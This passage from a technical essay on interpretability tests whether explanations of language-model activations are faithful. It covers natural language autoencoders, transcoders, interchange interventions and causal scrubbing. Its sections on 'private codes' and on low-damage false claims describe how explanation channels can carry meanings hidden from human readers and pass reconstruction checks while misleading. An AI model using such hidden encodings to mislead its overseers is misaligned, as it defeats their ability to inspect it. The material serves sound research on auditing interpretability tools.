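Deleting claims tests more directly whether reconstruction depends on their truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues split explanations from the Opus 4.6 NLA into claims, checked each claim against the text, and deleted them one at a time. Deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting one related to the text increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy, and they describe the reconstructor as only a weak check on individual claims.

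This is probably the best evidence that reconstruction favours truth, but Šekrst and Geld offer another explanation. If the reconstructor responds only to how close a claim's content is to the activation, true claims should matter most, related false claims less, and unrelated ones least, which is the order the experiment found. They add that false claims should become rarer during training if the objective penalised them effectively, yet their rate stayed roughly flat. The experiment also tested only claims about the input text, not claims about what the model was doing, which are the ones people most want to rely on.

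Closer reconstruction and true claims go together on average, so the effect of deleting a claim is weak evidence that the claim is true. It can't settle whether any particular claim is true.

#### Flipping claims

Dingeto replaced single claims with false alternatives instead of deleting them. If z is an explanation, z′ the same explanation with one claim flipped, and r the rescaled score, the effect of the flip is

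Δr = r(z) − r(z′)

In Dingeto's terms, the reconstruction depends on a claim if Δr is above a threshold. A language model made the edits, and a check removed those that changed more than the intended claim. The check matters because an earlier set of edits often rewrote the surrounding words, which inflated the result about sevenfold.

The reconstruction depended on 4.2% of the 1,517 specific claims at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05, and 1.6% at 0.10. So someone could make almost any one of these claims false and keep nearly the same score.

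Dingeto stresses that the 2% is a lower bound, because reconstruction is not very sensitive to single facts. In a control using a related method, the score detected a topic known to be in the activation in only 28% of cases. If the flip test misses the same proportion, the true figure would be around 7%. This is a rough estimate because the control did not use flips.

Many of the specific facts may also be missing from the activation. Linear probes recovered specific facts from it only about a third as accurately as the general topic. If so, the verbalizer's confident statements of these facts are guesses, and checking them would do little to improve the reconstructor's output.

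#### Swapping all the specifics at once

Dingeto concludes that the score comes mainly from an explanation's gist. A forum post, *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, reports a result that seems to contradict this. The author trained an NLA for Qwen-3.6-27B to an FVE of 0.41. About 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in its explanations had no support in the text. Swapping all of these for others of the same kind, such as one company for another, lowered the FVE by 0.219, or about half. Rewriting the topics and style while keeping the specifics lowered it by only 0.072. The difference was even larger on a checkpoint released by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

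The two findings may be compatible, since false specifics can help reconstruction considerably as a group even when almost none of them matters alone. An explanation often mentions the same name several times, so flipping one claim leaves other mentions in place, while swapping every name removes them all. Many small contributions could also add up to a large effect. And the swap covered quotations, which may have included the final words that seem to matter so much.

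#### Choosing a better lie

A carefully chosen false claim can lower the reconstruction score even less. On a version of the small model Pythia-160M, Dingeto replaced true words in explanations with words that did not appear in the text. A random false word lowered the score by 0.173, while the least damaging of 64 candidates lowered it by 0.022. This is what we would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument, since a false word close enough to the right region of activation space should score nearly as well as the true one. It is also a reason not to use reconstruction to detect lies when someone has an incentive to write misleading explanations.

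#### Rewarding truth separately

The forum post then adds a second training reward, equal to the share of names and numbers in the explanation that also appear in the source text. Over 800 steps this share rose from 12% to 42%, but reconstruction barely improved, with FVE going from 0.413 to 0.419. The measure counts only exact matches, so the verbalizer could raise it by copying more words from the input, which would make the explanations more accurate but no more informative about the model.

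Bazzani and Mossing used a broader reward, in which a language model judged whether claims were true. Applying it for the last 50 training steps improved accuracy substantially with little harm to most other scores, so accurate explanations evidently require a separate reward for truth. Applying it throughout training made the explanations vague and full of hedges.

### Private codes

In principle, a verbalizer and reconstructor could agree on a completely different meaning for every word. Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score would be affected. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor, and σ any rule that exchanges texts one for one, such as swapping "Texas" and "Belgium" wherever they appear. If the verbalizer applies the rule and the reconstructor reverses it, the result is

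(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

where ∘ means applying one function after another. The same activation goes in and the same reconstruction comes out, so the FVE and the splice score are unchanged. But a person reading the explanation would now believe that the model was thinking about Belgium.

The proof shows that such codes are possible, but not that training produces them, and the warm start and the readability penalty both discourage them. To test whether they develop anyway, Dingeto trained small transformers on 120,000 stories written to a fixed template, so that every fact was known. Each story had a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The NLA had to explain an activation taken after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending.

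One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass, and later had her juggling and finding a bead. The NLA's explanation had Mia at a market with a mirror, then painting and finding a shell. It scored 0.94 out of 1. Flipping each word in turn gave these results:

| Word in the explanation | True? | Drop in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| market | No | 0.10 |
| mirror | No | 0.11 |
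| paint | No | 0.14 |
| shell | No | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended clearly on three false words and barely on the one true word. The activation could not have contained the activity, "paint", because the model hadn't reached it yet, so the word must have been carrying some other information. Dingeto calls these words *private codes*, and they appeared in all five runs of standard training.

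With the original reconstructor, between 53% and 89% of the claims in the affected categories influenced the reconstruction. With a new reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's explanations in training, only 8% to 23% did. True claims kept their influence, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse at the task but lacked the private meanings the original had learned.

It is less clear that full-sized NLAs have private codes. Denamganaï looked for them by swapping reconstructors between the Qwen and Gemma NLAs. Each reconstructor turned an explanation and a set of candidate accounts into vectors, and the test picked the account whose vector was closest to the explanation's. Gemma's reconstructor did no worse than Qwen's own on Qwen's explanations. On Gemma's explanations, Gemma's own reconstructor did better for some sets of candidates, which suggests that Gemma's NLA had developed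 some conventions of its own. But both NLAs did badly at separating true accounts from false ones, so private codes can't be the main reason for that failure.

Paraphrasing is a weaker test for such codes than an independent reconstructor, which can rely only on the words' ordinary meanings. If "market" has come to stand for something else, a paraphrase that still mentions a market may preserve the code.

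### Steering and patching with edited explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether explanations relate to the model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", which the model normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit.

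They then rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two vectors, Δ, gives a direction from "rabbit" to "mouse". They added it to the original activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. With α at 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers put the success rate at roughly 50%, and some of the completions were odd.

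The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanations and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random vector had less effect. However, small changes to the prompt altered how often the model chose even numbers, and the experiment did not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

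Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words matter here, but they don't think this vindicates the reconstruction score. In their view, the experiment shows that the activation affects the choice of number, but not whether the activation is a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain answers, since all of these could respond to the same steering. They still think the method could help check explanations. If editing a claim doesn't change the reconstruction, researchers should mark the claim as unverified. If it does, they can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts.

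Steering can also work when the explanation is false. The model had been planning to write "rabbit", yet the reconstructor turned an explanation about a mouse into a direction that affected the model. Successful steering therefore shows that the reconstructor can translate words into directions the model uses, but not that the verbalizer chose the right words. One control would be to edit an explanation from an unrelated animal to "mouse" and steer with that difference. If that worked equally well, the original mention of a rabbit would have contributed nothing to the result.

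The researchers also tried *direct patching*, a splice at a single token. They replaced the activation at the line break with the reconstruction from the mouse explanation, scaled to the original activation's length. This did not change Opus 4.6's behaviour. They suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or have been reconstructed imperfectly. On Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA at the layer where earlier work had found the planning, the same kind of patch consistently made the model write "mouse".

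The result on Opus 4.6 is a small but direct example of a splice test passing a false explanation. The researchers spliced in an activation built from text about a mouse, and the model's completion didn't change. Judged by the completion, the false explanation did as well as a perfect one would have. The same test would have caught the error on Haiku 3.5, because that model produced the wrong rhyme. A splice can separate true statements from false ones only where the model's output depends on what those statements are about.

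### Auditing scores over training

Even if good reconstruction can't show that a particular statement is true, NLAs that reconstruct better might still give more useful explanations overall. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tracked three NLAs through training and found that scores on five tests of whether explanations contained known information rose with FVE. Some of the gains were small, such as from 83% to 86% on a classification test.

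Bazzani and Mossing's results are more mixed. They trained 12 NLAs for Qwen3-8B, using four versions of the training method with three runs each, and tested them regularly over 500 steps. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, some scores kept rising, such as the one for finding a secret word that the model had learned to hide, while others stayed flat, such as the one for identifying whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

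Two scores fell while reconstruction kept improving. In one test, the model had to answer a maths problem without writing any working, and a judge checked whether the explanation mentioned a plausible method. In the other, the test was whether the explanations indicated roughly when a passage of prose from between 1700 and 1920 was written.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that these kinds of information are in the activation but contribute little to reconstructing it. An explanation has limited space, so as training goes on, the verbalizer may drop a remark about the method in favour of details that improve the reconstruction. The flat scores may instead be due to the activations holding little information about how the model would have answered without the hint, in which case no amount of training would help.

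Explanations can still be useful. When Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B about an author's age, an author's native language or the period of a book, it usually answered more accurately from NLA explanations of a few activations than from the text. But someone choosing an NLA by its reconstruction score would pick the version from the end of training, even though a version trained for a fifth as long did better on the maths and historical-period tests.

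## Matching outputs by a different mechanism

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output on every test input and still compute it differently. Splicing in the transcoder's output then leaves the model's output on those inputs unchanged, but the features and connections that researchers read off the transcoder describe a computation the model doesn't perform.

SAEs are less exposed to this problem because their features describe only what an activation contains, not how the model produced it. Olah argues that such a description may be a poor basis for understanding the model's computation, but that it won't mislead anyone as long as the features are understandable and account for the activation. (This is a little generous, since two SAEs can list quite different features for the same activation.) A transcoder's features stand for steps in a computation, of the form "when the input contains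 this, add that to the output", and a step can be wrong even when the result is right. Olah thinks that researchers, himself included, underestimated how big a change it was to move from SAEs to transcoders in 2024.

A transcoder's mechanism can differ only so much from that of the MLP it replaces, because it has only one nonlinear step and must match the MLP's output immediately afterwards. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues hope that training on a broad range of text and matching the output of each MLP, not just the final prediction, will have a similar effect. But they say that even zero error on the training data would not guarantee the same mechanism. Two toy models show how mechanisms can differ when outputs match, one within a single layer and the other across two.

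### A transcoder that memorises a data point

Olah's toy model is a layer that returns the absolute value of each number in its input:

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

This takes two neurons per number, one for positive values and one for negative. In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the layer's own neurons.

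Olah then changed the data and left the layer alone. A fixed share of the examples became copies of one point p, which has 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else. The layer treats p like any other input. But when p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature, which contributes

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output, where λ and b are learned numbers. The feature recognises p and writes p, so Olah calls it a *datapoint feature*. The transcoder still had features for the first three numbers, but they had shifted so that they no longer responded to p.

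Datapoint features of this kind form only when the transcoder's training data repeats an example and a penalty favours few active features. A transcoder needs three active features to handle p faithfully, but only one if it uses a datapoint feature. At 5% repetition, this reduces the number of active features by an average of 0.1 per example. The reduction would be almost zero without the repetition, and it lowers the training loss only if there is a penalty. Olah varied the repetition rate and the penalty strength, and found that the amount of memorisation depended on their product. Repetition is probably common in the data used for language models, since web text contains many copies of documents such as software licences. A datapoint feature is correct if the model has also memorised the text, but in this case the model had not memorised p.

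The transcoder's output is right on p itself, so a splice test would reveal no error on p, however many copies it included. The difference appears when p changes slightly. For example, let λ be 1 and b be 2, with the other features staying inactive. If the first number drops from 1 to 0.9, the original layer returns 0.9, 1 and 1 in the first three places. In the transcoder, p·x falls to 2.9, so the datapoint feature's value falls to 0.9 and the transcoder returns 0.9 in all three places, wrongly linking three independent numbers.

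### Jacobian matching

The *Jacobian* of a layer is a matrix that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers at p, the two Jacobians in this example are

| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Transcoder | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Olah proposes adding a penalty on the difference to the transcoder's training:

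‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries, which is 6 here.

Many sets of weights describe the same layer, so differences in weights don't always mean differences in mechanism. For example, reordering the neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, doesn't change what the layer does. Neither change affects the Jacobian of a ReLU layer, which is the sum over active neurons of each neuron's output weights multiplied by its input weights. Across many inputs, the Jacobian also reflects which neurons are active together.

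Computing the whole matrix would take far too much compute. For activations of 4,096 numbers, it has almost 17 million entries, and it is different for every token. Olah therefore uses an estimate based on a random vector v:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖² = average over v of ‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖²

The formula holds if the entries of v are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. (Olah's version includes a constant for other scalings.) It works because products of two different entries of v average to zero, which leaves only the squared entries of the matrix. In the example, suppose each entry of v is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The squared length is 12 if all three signs agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and 4 otherwise. The average is 6, which matches the formula.

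Each draw takes roughly one extra pass through the layer instead of thousands. The method predates transcoders, and *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) used random projections to train classifiers to be robust to small changes in the input. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) writes the estimate as a short loop that draws v from a normal distribution, computes its product with the Jacobian in a forward pass, and averages the squared lengths over several draws.

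In the toy model, the penalty removed the datapoint feature, but the features for the first three numbers remained slightly off. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and raises two problems with the method.

The first problem is that a transcoder might change its Jacobian a lot while adding little to a penalty on the size of activations. A feature with very large weights and a very negative bias can do this because it is barely active. Researchers who study adversarial attacks call a similar problem *gradient masking*. Olah found that a tanh penalty, which comes closer to counting active features, helps significantly.

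A perfect match to the model's Jacobian may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, activating that feature should produce one large component in the Jacobian and nine small ones, which come from the neurons' other roles. A transcoder that matched all ten components would reproduce this interference.

### Jacobians of real transcoders

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of transcoders and those of the original MLP, using the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues had studied. The similarity seemed to fall as the transcoders got larger. Ameisen and colleagues saw a milder decline with size when they perturbed their cross-layer transcoders, even though the larger ones matched the original model's most probable token more often. Making a transcoder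 larger may therefore improve its splice score while making its mechanism less faithful.

Shabalin and Piotrowski report a similarity of only about 0.3 for a transcoder at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Nearly all of it came from neuron features, which each copy one of the MLP's own neurons. Those features alone scored about 0.3, and all the others together scored about 0.05.

Some of the gap between 0.3 and 1 is unavoidable. With about 50 active features, a transcoder's Jacobian is a sum of about 50 simple terms, while the MLP's is a sum of thousands. But in late layers, keeping the same number of the MLP's own neurons gave a similarity 0.1 to 0.2 higher, so the number of terms can't fully explain the gap.

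Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that reconstruction hardly constrains which features a transcoder learns. They trained one transcoder from the usual random initialization and another whose features started near the MLP's neurons. The second reached the same loss faster. After training, 11% of the first transcoder's features had input directions similar to a neuron's, compared with 92% of the second's.

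### Two steps collapsed into one

Cross-layer transcoders have another way to go wrong, because a feature in an early layer can write directly to the outputs of later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this on a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The network computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons and the second has one:

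e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is true and b is false, e is 1. If a is false and b is true, f is 1. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The output i is therefore 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d.

A cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer, trained on all 16 possible inputs, reconstructed the output of both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four each recognised one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four handled the cases in which a pair was equal.

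A splice test on every possible input would find no damage. But the transcoder's account is wrong, because in it the first layer produces the answer directly. In the real network, the second-layer neuron computes the answer from e, f, g and h, and nothing else writes it.

A stricter comparison of values wouldn't catch the error either. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate activations match the model's at each layer. The transcoder seems to pass, since its reconstructions are exact after both layers, but it misrepresents which values depend on which. Suppose e and g are both 1, and someone sets e to 0 between the two layers. In the real network, i drops from 1 to 0, but in the transcoder it stays at 1 because the first-layer features have already determined its value.

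The researchers also trained an ordinary transcoder for each layer, and these reconstructed the outputs perfectly too. The second-layer transcoder read only e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does. It could have read a, b, c and d instead, because they are still in the residual stream, but the first-layer transcoder could not produce the second layer's output for it.

### Why the sparsity penalty favours the shortcut

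In the training method of Ameisen and colleagues, the penalty on each feature is proportional to

tanh(k · ‖W‖ · z)

where z is how active the feature is, k is a constant, and W is a single long vector made by joining everything the feature writes to every layer. The length of a joined vector grows slowly. A feature that writes equally strongly to 10 layers has a W only √10, or about 3.2, times as long as a feature that writes to one, whereas 10 separate features would have a combined length of 10.

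The tanh makes the difference larger because it levels off. If k · ‖W‖ · z is 1 for a feature that writes to one layer, the penalty is 0.76. Writing to a second layer adds 0.13, while activating a second feature adds another 0.76. Transcoders that limit the number of active features directly, such as TopK transcoders, don't penalize extra layers.

The penalty also applies only to active features, so a lookup table's unused entries add nothing to it. When the answer in the Boolean example is true, the lookup table needs one active feature, while a faithful account needs at least one in each layer.

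However, the dictionary has a fixed size, and a lookup table grows quickly with the number of pairs. With 10 pairs instead of two, the model would need 21 neurons, but the table would need 1,024 features just for the cases where the answer is true. The researchers acknowledge that such shortcuts may not be feasible for larger problems. In a language model, shortcuts seem most likely for combinations that are common in the training text.

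One proposed fix is to add up the lengths for each layer separately, so that writing to 10 layers is penalized 10 times as much as writing to one. The researchers had not tested this, and someone who tried a version of it on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. Another is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, but this would make it harder to represent cases where the model actually carries the same information through many layers.

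### Signs of the shortcut in language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a language model, so the evidence from language models is indirect. On GPT-2 small, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder and a set of per-layer transcoders in the same way, with about 12 to 15 active features per layer. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers of active features in every layer. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many in the first layer as in later ones, as we would expect if its early features were performing computation that the model does in later layers.

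The experiment on Gemma-2-2B used existing transcoders to trace which layers' features contributed to the most probable next token on several dozen prompts. The contributions built up steadily through the network with per-layer transcoders, but almost all came from the first two layers with the cross-layer transcoder. This comparison is less controlled because different groups trained the two kinds of transcoder.

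The two kinds of transcoder also gave different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B completes the MIT software licence, where "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" should continue with "sell". The per-layer transcoders had one group of features for forms of "sell" and another for lists of present-tense verbs, which suggests that the model combines general grammar with some memorisation. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the verb-list features, and its graph looked like pure memorisation.

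Some independent evidence supports the verb-list features. They were active on 11 of 20 new lists of verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model couldn't have memorised. But the researchers accept that the cross-layer transcoder could be right about this case and the per-layer ones wrong.

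Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a similar discrepancy in their own work. With per-layer transcoders, the prompt about Copenhagen also produced a feature for Denmark, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other through later layers. The cross-layer graph moves the Copenhagen features to the first layer and shows none of this. They say that if the original model contains this loop, their cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful.

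Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that, in two other cross-layer transcoders, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron (correlations between −0.59 and −0.93). They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. However, a feature that several layers really compute together might not resemble any single neuron either.

### Does the mechanism matter if the predictions are right?

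One reader of the Boolean study objected that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new kinds of input, and suggested testing the toy transcoders on inputs other than +1 and −1. Lange, who co-wrote the study, agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the original on new data, and mentioned an unexplained finding that cross-layer transcoders fail on memorised text. But Lange considers faithfulness a stronger requirement than matching behaviour. Two models could multiply every pair of numbers correctly and still use different algorithms, such as repeated addition and the method taught in school. The reader was happy to leave the definition of faithfulness open, but still cared only about wrong predictions.

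A simplified version of the shortcut shows how hard such predictions can be to find. Replace the trained lookup table with four features, one for each input that makes the answer true, such as

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

and add them up. The sum equals i on all 16 inputs, and in fact for all values of a, b, c and d between −1 and 1. To find a difference, we have to go outside that range. With a = b = 0, c = 2 and d = −1, the original network returns 1 and the shortcut returns 0. (The trained transcoder may fail sooner, since its features are not exactly these.)

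If only predictions matter, the splice test is the right kind of test, but ordinary text isn't enough. Researchers should also run it on slightly altered versions of passages that appear often in the training data, because these would reveal a datapoint feature.

In Lange's view, no splice score can establish faithfulness, even one measured on every possible input. A bad score can still count against a transcoder, because a transcoder that followed the same steps as the model would have produced the same output. But a bad score doesn't show whether the transcoder uses a different mechanism or just lacks some features.

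The two views differ less if changes to a model's intermediate values also count as new inputs. To multiply 6 by 4, repeated addition goes through 6, 12, 18 and 24. Adding 1 to the running total halfway through changes the result to 25, and a method without a running total can't respond in the same way. Setting e to 0 exposes the Boolean shortcut for the same reason. An ordinary splice test makes no such changes.

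Interventions may not single out one algorithm either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several algorithms could be causally aligned with the same network, and raises the question of whether an explanation needs to be unique.

I think the choice between these views should depend on what someone wants to know. Either kind of transcoder is enough to predict the Boolean network's answers on its 16 inputs. But if someone wants to know whether the network first computes that a and b differ, the per-layer transcoders include that step and the cross-layer transcoder omits it, even though their splice scores are the same.

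## Other tests of faithfulness

Distinguishing the two transcoders for the Boolean network requires a test that does more than compare outputs. Some of these tests suit a particular kind of explainer or doubt. For example, claim flips and independent reconstructors are used for text explanations, Jacobian matching for transcoders, and random-direction controls for SAE errors. Most of the more general tests intervene on the model and check whether it responds as the explanation predicts.

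### Necessity tests

A necessity test keeps the error term and discards the reconstruction, the reverse of a splice test. If the explanation contains everything that a task needs, performance on the task should collapse when the model has only the error term.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, ran both tests on GPT-2 small. They used the task about Mary and John from earlier, where the model has to name the receiver instead of repeating the giver. Earlier work had traced this skill to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some of them detect the repeated name, others suppress attention to it, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. In one part of the circuit at a time, the researchers replaced each activation h with

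h̄ + (h − ĥ)

where h̄ is the average activation on the task. The average keeps what all the prompts have in common, such as their grammar. Performance here is the logit difference D, the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated name, which averages about 3.3 in the intact model. The score is

necessity score = 1 − |D_mean − D_error| / |D_mean − D_clean|

D_clean comes from the intact model, D_mean from replacing the activations with h̄, and D_error from replacing them with h̄ plus the error term. If D_clean is 3.3, D_mean is 0.3 and D_error is 1.2 (the last two values are invented), the score is 0.7, because keeping the error term preserves 30% of the performance that ablation removes.

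As a benchmark for SAEs, the researchers also built dictionaries from what they knew about each prompt, namely the two names and their order. For example, their feature for "the receiver is Mary" is the average activation on prompts where that is true, minus the overall average. These dictionaries did well on both tests with only three active features per activation. SAEs trained on the task's own sentences did significantly but not disastrously worse, and SAEs trained on web text did worse still.

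The two tests can give different results when a model stores the same information twice. Suppose the activation on the Dallas prompt represents Texas in two directions, either of which is enough to produce "Austin", and the SAE has a feature for only one. The splice test shows no damage, because the reconstruction keeps that copy. In the necessity test, the model still answers "Austin" because the error term contains the other copy, which shows that the SAE missed it.

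The test becomes less informative as reconstruction improves. When the error term is tiny, little more than the average activation remains, so performance collapses regardless of the explanation's quality, and the identity map gets a perfect score. The test should be more useful for explainers that leave a large error, as current NLAs do. Makelov and colleagues also point out that it measures the quality of a whole dictionary and can't show whether separate features represent separate concepts.

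### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention swaps information between two prompts instead of removing it. Researchers start with a hypothesis about the model's algorithm. For two-digit addition, they might hypothesize that the model adds the ones digits, stores whether there is a 1 to carry, and uses that stored value when it adds the tens digits.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an interchange intervention. The model adds 27 and 64 in the base prompt, which requires a carry, and 18 and 11 in the source prompt, which doesn't. The researchers run the model on both prompts, copy the part of the activation that supposedly holds the carry from the source run into the base run, and let the model finish. If that part does hold the carry, the answer should drop from 91 to 81. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps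 after which the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. The test is based on the theory of *causal abstraction*, in which an algorithm describes a network if both respond the same way to matching interventions.

A variable such as the carry is often spread over many neurons. Atticus Geiger and colleagues therefore developed *distributed alignment search*, which learns an *alignment map* φ, usually a rotation, that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. Researchers choose how many coordinates should hold the variable, then train φ so that swapping those coordinates and applying φ⁻¹ produces the predicted answers.

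Unlike a splice test, this test checks an intermediate step. In the Boolean network, copying e and f from another input can change the answer, so it exposes the cross-layer transcoder's shortcut, as setting e to 0 does.

#### Maps that do the work themselves

The main criticism is that a flexible map can make almost any hypothesis succeed. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) repeated one of Geiger's experiments, in which a small network checks whether x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄ have the same truth value. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which seemed to be evidence of where the network holds the two comparisons. With a more powerful non-linear map, the fall disappeared. Accuracy exceeded 80% even on untrained networks with random weights. On a version of the task with Mary and John, it reached 100% for language models with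 random weights.

They also prove that, if the map φ is unrestricted, any algorithm can be aligned with any network that gives the right answers, under fairly weak conditions. One is that no two inputs produce the same activation. The map can then identify both inputs, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and put the network into a state that produces that output. The proof doesn't show that training will find a map that works on new inputs, but the experiments used held-out data.

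One response is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends this restriction as plausible and notes that nobody had found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained language model. Linear maps were also less likely to give misleading results in the experiments with names, where they came close to perfect accuracy only after the language model was fully trained.

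#### Parasite features

The 2026 paper shows that linear maps can mislead too. Suppose two directions in the activation matter for addition. The value along the first, D, is 1 when a sum needs a carry and −1 when it doesn't, but the later layers never read it. The later layers do read the second, S, which is 0 on every normal prompt. A negative S lowers the answer by 10, and a positive S raises it by 10. (This example is invented.) An alignment map could use the coordinates

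u = D, v = S − D

The base prompt needs a carry, so u = 1 and v = −1. Copying u = −1 from the source gives D = −1 and S = u + v = −2, and the answer drops by 10, as predicted. Swaps in the other direction raise the answer by 10, and swaps between two prompts of the same kind change nothing. Interchange accuracy is therefore perfect, so researchers would conclude that the model uses u to carry, even though D has no effect on the model's normal answers. Sutter and colleagues call such a result a *parasite feature*.

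They found one in Llama-3.1-8B. Rotations alone had failed to locate the carry, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates succeeded. They then deleted those two dimensions to test whether the model needed them. Its accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with 99.1% after deleting two random dimensions. As they acknowledge, models can compensate for missing parts, so this doesn't prove that the dimensions play no role. It may be more telling that the same kind of map could connect the carry to changes in the answer other than 10, which no correct method of addition would produce. In the small model Pythia-1B, they also appeared to find an incorrect rule that female subjects take plural verbs.

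One suggested test compares the direction that separates prompts with the direction that steers the output. For real agreement between subject and verb, the direction that separated singular from plural prompts also pushed the output towards the matching verb. For the parasite features, the two directions were at right angles. The proposal doesn't make right angles a requirement for parasitism, so this test could miss some cases.

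### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, introduced *causal scrubbing* in 2022. The method tests an explanation by changing whatever shouldn't matter if the explanation is right. The explanation has to specify which parts of the model affect the output and which property of the input each part responds to. If a part is irrelevant according to the explanation, researchers replace its activation with the one from a random other input. If a part is supposed to respond to only one property of the input, they use the activation from a random input that shares that property. Then they measure how much of the model's performance remains.

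We can apply this to the two accounts of the Boolean network. On the cross-layer account, e, f, g and h have no effect on the answer i. So we replace all four with their values on a random input before the second layer reads them, and the network gives the answer for that random input instead. A quarter of all inputs have the answer true, so the new answer agrees with the original one with probability

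(1/4)² + (3/4)² = 62.5%

Always answering "false" would do better, at 75%. Under the per-layer account, e and f matter only through whether a and b differ, so scrubbing may swap e = 1, f = 0 for e = 0, f = 1, which leaves their sum and the answer unchanged. The per-layer account scores 100%, so causal scrubbing distinguishes two explanations that the splice test can't.

Redwood also used the method on small language models. The simplest account of how a two-layer model repeats phrases from earlier in a text recovered well under half of the model's performance. The researchers had to refine the account considerably before it recovered most of the performance.

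An explanation can pass causal scrubbing by calling nothing irrelevant, because there is then nothing to replace. Like the splice test, causal scrubbing therefore needs a limit on how complicated an explanation may be. If researchers look only at the average, harm on some inputs can cancel improvements on others. Mixing activations from several inputs can also create combinations that don't normally occur in the model, so a correct explanation may do badly. To apply the test to an NLA, someone would first have to turn a paragraph of English into precise claims about which inputs the model treats alike, which could introduce many errors.

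### Changing a single feature

A splice test doesn't use the features' labels, but an experiment that swaps features can test them. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This supported both the labels and the proposed chain of reasoning. If the first feature had stood for hot weather, or if the model had memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin, there would have been no reason to expect Sacramento.

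SAEBench includes a larger version of this test, called RAVEL. It takes two words, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo", and learns which SAE features to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to change a chosen fact. The *cause* score measures how often the model then places Paris in Japan. The *isolation* score measures how often other facts stay the same, such as that people in Paris speak French. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports a cause score of 0.68 and an average of the two scores of 0.71 for a widely used SAE on Gemma-2-2B, which implies an isolation score of about 0.74.

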